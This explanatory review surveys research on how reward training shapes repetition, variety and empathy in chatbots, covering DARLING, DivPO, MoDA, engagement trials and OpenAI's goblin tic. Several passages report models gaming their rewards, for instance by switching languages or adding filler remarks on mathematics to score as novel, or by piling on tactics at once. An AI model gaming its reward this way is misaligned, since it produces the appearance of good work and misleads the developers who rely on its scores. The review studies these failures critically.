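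Rewarding variety backfired in one variant, which scored the model on how many different tactics it used within one reply, regardless of which ones the previous reply had used. The models began using more than eight of the ten tactics at once, including talking about their own experiences. The larger model's score for shifting the focus to itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5. Average empathy fell below its level before training.

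### Someone else's previous reply

The most serious limitation of the MINT experiment is that the models never held a conversation. The test used 50 conversations between a person in distress and a human supporter. At each turn, the model saw the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply, which the researchers scored and discarded. The history for the next turn contained the human supporter's reply instead. Zhan and colleagues explain that inserting the model's reply would have made the distressed person's next message nonsensical, and that live tests with distressed people would need careful safeguards.

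In the paper's worked examples, stickiness compares the model's reply with the human supporter's previous reply, so it measures whether the model copies a person's tactics rather than repeats its own. A model that used the same four tactics in every reply would score zero if the human supporters never used any of them.

The published examples suggest that this matters. They show replies at one point in each of three conversations, about burnout, a first attempt at therapy and a lost job. When trained on quality alone, the larger model begins all three replies with "It sounds like you're carrying a lot". When trained with the novelty reward, it begins all three with "It sounds like you're" and ends them by asking about a small or first step. The untrained model opens each reply differently. Three examples can't establish a pattern, but they show repetition across conversations that the stickiness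 score would miss.

The empathy scores may also be unreliable, because the researchers checked their model judge against experts only on human-written replies, which were far shorter. It is unknown whether the judge can tell a helpful 200-word reply from a merely effusive one.

### Rewarding different answers to the same message

MINT's novelty reward compares a reply with the previous turn. Making sampled replies less alike requires comparing each one with other replies to the same message, which an ordinary reward model never does. Soft Preference Learning addresses this problem by changing the KL penalty, verbalized sampling by changing the prompt, and other methods by changing which replies training rewards.

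Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from 2025, rewards variety by changing how the pairs for DPO are chosen. The model writes a batch of replies to each message, and a reward model scores them. The preferred reply is the most unusual of the good ones, and the rejected reply is a common one of poor quality. If most of a batch of cat names are "Smokey" and one is "Pewter", DivPO would train the model towards "Pewter", as long as it scored above the quality threshold.

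Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, use reinforcement learning instead. Their method, DARLING, multiplies two numbers:

reward = quality × share of the other replies that differ in meaning

A classifier trained on human labels decides whether two replies mean the same thing. Suppose a model writes four replies to the user whose dog has died. Two are stock condolences with a quality of 1.0, one is the question "What was she like?" with a quality of 0.8, and one is a loop with a quality of 0. Each condolence differs from two of the three other replies, so its reward is 1.0 × 2/3, or 0.67. The question differs from all three, so its reward stays at 0.8, now higher than that of either condolence. The loop also differs from all three, but its reward is 0 because its quality is 0.

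The researchers trained Llama chat models on 10,000 messages from real chatbot users. The table gives two results. The first is how often GPT-4o preferred a model's replies to a standard set, adjusted for length. The second comes from NoveltyBench, a test that asks for several answers to one message and counts those that are meaningfully different:

| Model and training | Wins | Different answers |
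|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quality reward only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, quality reward only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

The second row is strong evidence that optimizing a quality score alone narrows a model. The smaller Llama lost three fifths of its different answers, but its share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%, so counting word sequences would barely have revealed the loss. DivPO prevented most of the loss but gave up about five points of quality. DARLING appears to have improved both quality and variety.

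Part of DARLING's quality advantage comes from an unrelated change. GRPO normally divides each group's rewards by their spread, so even tiny differences between replies affect training as much as large ones. DARLING omits this step. When the researchers also removed it from quality-only training, that model's win rate rose to 52.6%, cutting DARLING's lead from 6.5 points to 2.6. On creative writing messages, the lead almost disappeared, at 68.8% against 68.1%. DARLING's replies were still more varied, since the quality-only model gave just 2.28 different answers. DARLING's count would have been lower, at 3.35, with the division left in, so small, unreliable reward differences probably contribute to the loss of variety.

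The measure of variety also gives DARLING an advantage. The researchers trained DARLING's classifier on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's own classifier, so the model's training closely resembled the test.

One of the published examples raises doubts about the quality scores too. A user asks for one shop to buy a leather wallet from and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggests Fossil once, Bellroy twice and Coach once. These answers are more varied, but each includes several lines of unwanted explanation.

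Li and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other reply. On open-ended messages, this kept quality high but produced only 3.59 different answers. On mathematics, the model gamed the reward by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

### Numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) describes MoDA, a method that beats both DivPO and DARLING in the paper's own tests, though sometimes with greater drawbacks. MoDA trains one model to answer in six numbered roles. The instruction is only "You are role 1" and so on up to "You are role 6", with no description of personality. Each role's reply earns a bonus based on how far its meaning is from the nearest of the other five replies. Unlike MINT, MoDA gives this bonus only if the reply passes a quality threshold, which is based on five earlier replies by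 the untrained model to the same message.

The roles make variety optional. A developer can leave out the instruction for questions with one right answer and use it when a user wants ideas. In 100 requests for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. These are the results on NoveltyBench, with variety measured by embedding distance and averaged over three runs:

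| Qwen3-8B version | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no thinking | 0.224 | 4.58 |
| DARLING, no thinking | 0.335 | 4.00 |
| DivPO, no thinking | 0.380 | 4.87 |
| MoDA, no thinking | 0.470 | 5.47 |
| Original, thinking | 0.258 | 4.90 |
| DivPO, thinking | 0.327 | 5.06 |
| MoDA, thinking | 0.800 | 3.39 |

Without thinking, MoDA was better on both quality and variety. With thinking, its variety tripled but its quality score fell by almost a third. The DARLING row uses that method's original recipe; a version trained on MoDA's data scored higher on quality (5.24) and lower on variety (0.281). All the models received the numbered-role instruction, which suits MoDA because only MoDA was trained to use it.

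The trade-off is visible in the answers to a request for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but one was *The Night Fire*, a recent crime novel that few such lists would include. Three others were *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, so some of the variety seems to come from switching between similar titles.

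A version that the researchers rewarded only for variety, with no quality control, produced the most diverse replies of all, but its accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests collapsed when it used the roles. Adding quality and variety together without a threshold worked only with a moderate weight on variety. A small weight had little effect, and a large one damaged accuracy.

A chatbot could use the roles to give different users different replies, or to try a new approach with one user at each turn. *Forty Shades of Blue* tests neither use, and its tasks are scientific ideas and open-ended requests, each answered in a single turn. A role that differs from five others on the first message might still open every later reply in the same way. Neither *Forty Shades of Blue* nor the DARLING paper measures empathy in conversation.

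## Evidence from chatbots in use

Tests with live users show that feedback can help a chatbot hold people's attention and resolve their complaints. The effect on repetition and empathy is much less clear, because companies mostly measure how long people chat, whether they come back and whether their problems get solved. When developers did measure repetition, training against it reduced it, but rewarding other things sometimes made repetition worse or created a new verbal habit.

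### Hand-written rewards in simulated talk

Researchers used reinforcement learning against dull replies years before chatbot developers had reward models fitted to human preferences. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, took a small network trained on film subtitles and had two copies of it talk to each other. A hand-written formula scored each line:

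reward = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

- r₁ is high if the line is unlikely to get a dull answer. The researchers listed eight dull answers, such as "I have no idea", and used the original network to estimate how likely each one was to come next.
- r₂ is high if the line differs from the same speaker's previous line. It is −log of the cosine between the two lines' encodings, so it is 0 for identical lines and 0.69 for a cosine of 0.5.
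- r₃ is a mutual information score, which keeps the line relevant to what came before.

Training added up the scores over up to five turns, so a reply could be rewarded for its effect on later turns, unlike in standard RLHF.

| Model | Turns before breakdown | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.68 | 0.62% | 1.5% |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 1.1% | 3.1% |
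| All three rewards | 4.48 | 1.7% | 4.1% |

A conversation counted as broken down when a speaker gave one of eight dull replies or reused more than 80% of the words in their previous line. The reward penalized almost the same behaviors, so the conversations were longer partly because the model had been trained to do well on this measure.

The human judgments are better evidence. Judges who compared the full model with the mutual information model preferred the full model only slightly on single replies (40% to 36%, with the rest ties) but strongly on whole five-turn conversations (72% to 12%). Judges who saw only single replies, as they usually do in RLHF, would have missed most of the improvement. The judges did not compare either model with the one trained only to imitate.

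Some of the improvement came from asking questions. The mutual information model answered "How old are you?" with "I'm 16", and the full model added "why are you asking?" Repetition also continued in a new form. In one conversation, the speakers kept cycling through "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel." r₂ did not penalize this because neither speaker said the same thing twice in a row. Li and colleagues attributed the loop to the model's memory of only two turns. They also thought that a hand-written reward could never cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that rewards from real people would be better.

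### Learning from live users' reactions

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used rewards from real people. The researchers put more than 40 dialogue models online for several months. Users could vote replies up or down, but few did, so the researchers also scored reactions automatically, for example by checking whether the user's next message was cheerful or contained laughter. The follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), used the 45,179 exchanges left after the team filtered out profanity and invalid messages.

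The new chatbots learned only from these stored exchanges, because learning from live users might teach them abusive language. But a network can greatly overrate replies that the stored data never contain, and it can't test those replies and correct the error. The researchers added a KL penalty to limit this overrating.

Without the penalty, a chatbot rewarded for asking questions replied almost entirely with questions and made every reply as long as it could. Many of its questions made no sense, such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbot was fluent but bland. It gave a generic and repetitive reply to "hey, what's up?", wishing the user a great day and then continuing, "so, i'm so excited, and i'm so excited to meet new people."

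Eighty crowdworkers then chatted with the finished chatbots for at least six turns each and gave 600 ratings on seven-point scales, 40 for each chatbot. The total in the last column also includes fluency and relatedness:

| Training | Quality | Diversity | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.65 | 4.05 | 3.08 | 16.03 |
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 1.30 | 1.15 | 2.18 | 8.70 |
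| Reinforcement learning, KL penalty | 2.23 | 2.65 | 2.28 | 12.18 |
| Same method, rewarded only for a positive tone | 1.90 | 1.88 | 3.20 | 12.05 |
| Same method, rewarded only for avoiding repetition | 2.48 | 2.95 | 3.65 | 15.48 |

The supervised chatbot had the highest total rating, and its biggest lead over the main reinforcement-learning versions was in diversity. In the transcripts, the reinforcement-learning chatbots also repeated themselves more, both within replies and across the conversation. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, these chatbots settled on a narrow range of conversation that had earned high rewards.

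The versions with a KL penalty got more laughter and more positive messages from users than the supervised chatbot did, so they had learned to get the responses that were rewarded. But people still thought they were worse to talk to than the supervised chatbot.

A direct reward for avoiding repetition worked best of the single rewards. The chatbot trained with it was rated higher for empathy than the supervised chatbot, although the margins of error overlap, but clearly lower for diversity. All these models were small recurrent networks, much weaker than current chat models, so the experiment is better evidence of how rewards can go wrong than of what modern RLHF will do.

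The researchers had also hoped to use longer conversations as a sign that users were enjoying themselves. In the 2020 data, however, upvoted replies did not score higher on conversation length. They didn't score higher on specificity either, so a reward based on those votes would have done little to discourage generic replies.

### Conversation length and return visits

Companies often want longer conversations. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) ran trials on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. The team had found that fine-tuning on standard conversational data gave bland replies, so the choice of fine-tuning data can affect how generic a chatbot is before anyone collects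 feedback.

The reward model learned from user behavior. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button for a new one, and a third combined the two. At each turn, the app showed the highest-scoring of four replies, without changing the chat model.

In a 30-day trial, each version had its own group of new users. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model:

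| Reward model predicts | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the lowest user retention of the three, at 12.1% compared with 24.7% for another version. The retention figures have errors of about 4.5 points each, but the gap is large enough that a developer who chose by conversation length alone would probably have picked the wrong version.

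Neither conversation length nor requests for a new reply measure variety or empathy. Someone might keep typing because the chatbot is kind, because it ends every message with a question, or because they want to know how a story ends. Response speed also affects length. Conversations became 3% shorter when the researchers added a one-second delay and 6% shorter with a two-second delay. A request for a new reply is closer to a complaint about the text, but it doesn't show whether the user found the reply dull, repetitive or out of character.

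The trials included a comparison with better supervised training. Pygmalion, a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J, lengthened conversations by 16% without a reward model. Adding a reward model to the original chatbot lengthened them by 37%, and adding one to Pygmalion lengthened them by 54%. The combined gain is about the sum of the two separate gains, so the reward model wasn't just making up for poor fine-tuning.

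Irvine and colleagues also trained the reward model on star ratings. Training it to predict whether a reply would get at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by about 10%, but training it to predict a four-star rating had no clear effect. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so there was more to gain from avoiding the few bad replies than from aiming for four stars.

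### Repetition in customer service

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, has measured repetition directly. Its app uses a chatbot to handle problems such as late orders and refunds. In 2025, its engineers complained that supervised fine-tuning tended to make such dialogue repetitive and rigid.

They collected the chatbot's own conversations and sorted them. Conversations with a correct solution, a satisfied user and good wording became new SFT examples. If the solution was correct but the wording was repetitive or awkward, another model rewrote the reply, and the original and the rewrite could then form a preference pair. The company tracked two satisfaction measures, one of which should fall and the other rise:

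| Training | Repetition rate | Measure 1 (lower is better) | Measure 2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.4% | 52.9% | 27.2% |
| Fine-tuned on good conversations | 45.1% | 28.2% | 48.2% |
| Also trained on bad conversations | 20.3% | 25.4% | 52.7% |

Fine-tuning on good conversations produced most of the gain in satisfaction. Adding bad conversations as rejected examples accounted for 25 of the 37 points by which repetition fell. This is some of the best evidence that rejected examples fix a problem that remains after imitating good ones, although Meituan doesn't define its repetition rate or its satisfaction measures. The engineers also chose the bad conversations partly for their repetition, so the result doesn't show that ordinary preference data would have the same effect.

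A separate test of DPO used cases where the chatbot had failed before. The updated model avoided repeating its script in 98.3% of the relevant cases, up from 89.5%. It improved less at avoiding requests for information it already had, from 73.7% to 78.9%. Avoiding those requests requires keeping track of what the user has said, and a model can vary its wording without learning to do so.

Meituan's reinforcement learning included an explicit penalty for repetition. One part of the reward dropped to a tenth of its full value if a reply's wording overlapped with the earlier dialogue by more than 80%, or if a single copied stretch made up more than half of the reply. Unlike the 2016 reward, this rule compares each reply with the whole conversation, so it would also penalize a longer cycle. It would not catch a chatbot that repeated the same idea in different words, such as by apologizing five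 times in five different ways.

The engineers also trained a reward model to judge how humanlike the dialogue was. After reinforcement learning with this model, 69.3% of replies received full marks, compared with 62.9% for a baseline that relied on similarity to reference answers. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.2%, but the solution rate fell from 78.6% to 72.1%. When an untrained judge served as the reward model, only 53.8% of replies received full marks. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the dialogue only when the judge had been trained on the company's standards.

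Meituan also tested rewritten replies in its telephone service, with about 13,000 contacts in each group. The resolution rate rose from 46.6% to 52.0%. The rewriting model was trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so the trial can't separate their effects. A resolved complaint also doesn't show that the customer found the chatbot caring.

### Learning from users' corrections

People who use general chatbots often explain what was wrong with a reply. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, analyzed WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of their messages, users tried an earlier request again and gave some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only about 1% of messages were praise.

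The researchers used this feedback to make preference pairs. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the unsatisfactory reply using the user's correction, and DPO trained the model to prefer the rewrite. In a second method, the model wrote 64 replies to a message, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Both methods also used a short description of the user's tastes, which a language model inferred from the user's past conversations.

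OpenAI's o3 model compared the new replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model won 32.5% of these comparisons, and the version trained on corrections won 52.0%. In a small study, ten people compared 50 replies each and preferred the two new versions to the starting model 73% and 74% of the time.

Jin and colleagues also ran SFT on the preferred replies alone. With both kinds of data, DPO did better than SFT on conversations from WildChat and on standard tests of instruction-following. The comparison is fair because both methods learned from the same preferred replies. But Meta had already trained the starting model with DPO, so the result applies to a further round of training, not to a model that has only had SFT.

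The corrections needed heavy filtering. Training on them improved the score on WildChat conversations by 23.4 points when a reward model removed bad rewrites and poor messages, but by only 2.5 points without that filtering.

The tests measured how well replies followed instructions and suited the user, so the effect on variety is unknown. In a sample of 5,000 users, about 85% preferred serious replies and 5% preferred casual, humorous ones. Ordinary preference training would push the chatbot towards serious replies, while a description of each user's tastes would let it give the 5% the humorous replies they prefer. Replies would then differ more between users, but those to any one user might become more alike, since the same description accompanies every message.

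### Goblins in ChatGPT

In 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), provides unusually detailed evidence of how a reward can create a verbal habit in a chatbot people use every day.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, some users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics and found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI didn't publish how common the words had been before, so any one user may still have seen them rarely. The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger.

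Users could give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of its replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy replies therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of the word as other replies. This personality's instructions were to use playful language, which explains part of the difference.

Training explains more of the repetition. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same task.

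The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. The timing makes the company's explanation convincing, although it didn't report the most direct test, which would have been to train a second model without the reward.

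Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably helped sustain the habit of mentioning creatures. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as SFT examples, and the SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model can therefore learn a tic by imitating the outputs of an earlier model that acquired it through a reward.

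OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model not to mention them in Codex, the company's coding tool. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the instruction allowed mentions that were clearly relevant to the user's question.

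This case shows that a small bias in a reward can spread to settings where nobody intended it to apply. It doesn't prove that human preferences make chatbots repetitive. The reward was for a particular personality, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether it came from human comparisons, written rules or another model's judgment, so people may never have preferred the goblins.

### Overused words and human feedback

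*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested whether human preferences could explain a similar habit, the overuse of words such as "delve" and "underscore". It compared how two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, one only pretrained and the other the finished chat model, continued 9,853 abstracts from medical papers. The pretrained version used "underscore" 4 times per million words and the chat model used it 125 times. "Nuanced" rose from fewer than one use per million to 51.

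The chat model used some words significantly more often than the pretrained model did, and nearly all of these were also more common in its output than in the real abstracts. But the chat model had gone through both SFT and DPO, so either could have caused the change. Juzek and Ward attribute it mainly to human feedback because nobody has shown that SFT causes word overuse. This is a weak reason, since SFT examples written by an earlier chatbot could easily contain the same words.

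An experiment tested whether people prefer abstracts with more of the overused words. It used 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, and in each pair one abstract had many more of these words. The 400 recruits came from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. After careless or overly fast raters were excluded, the rest chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

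A preference that small could still matter. If two versions of a text are equally likely before training, the formula for the ideal model predicts that a 52.4% preference for one would raise its share from 50% to 72% at β = 0.1 and to more than 99.9% at β = 0.01.

It is less certain that the preference exists. The main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 choices. Juzek and Ward's second analysis accounts for this, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50%, which would mean no preference. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance would produce a gap that large about 13% of the time.

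The raters didn't favor every overused word. They chose the wordier abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time in the other pairs. "Nuanced" had the largest percentage increase of any word in the chat model, so a simple preference for overused words can't explain the whole pattern. The experiment used scientific abstracts, and people may want different words from a chatbot that is comforting them.

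### Verbal habits in newer models

Developers have since removed some of the best-known habits. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and a set of well-known AI phrases 29% less often than human writers.

Other habits have taken their place. Statements of what something is not were 12 times as common in GPT-6 Astra's writing as in people's. Claude models made comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people did, and Gemini used intensifiers 13 times as often. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), an October update, found that Claude Opus 5.5's word choice was closer to human writing than Opus 5's, while the GPT models' had moved further away.

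To get these figures, Graphite had the models summarize and rewrite 10,000 texts that people had written before ChatGPT, according to InternetUA's *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026, in Ukrainian). This keeps the topics the same for people and models, but the figures don't come from conversations, and a chatbot may have different habits when it answers a worried user.

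Models' writing habits vary by genre. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes research on the device of denying one description and replacing it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Models overused the device in some genres and underused it in others, so an average across genres could hide overuse in the genre where readers notice it most.

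*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that in conversations, leading models used more rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, and sentences with inanimate subjects than paraphrases of the same text did. The effects were smaller in essays. Distinct-n would count rare word sequences as variety, even if they make a reply harder to read.
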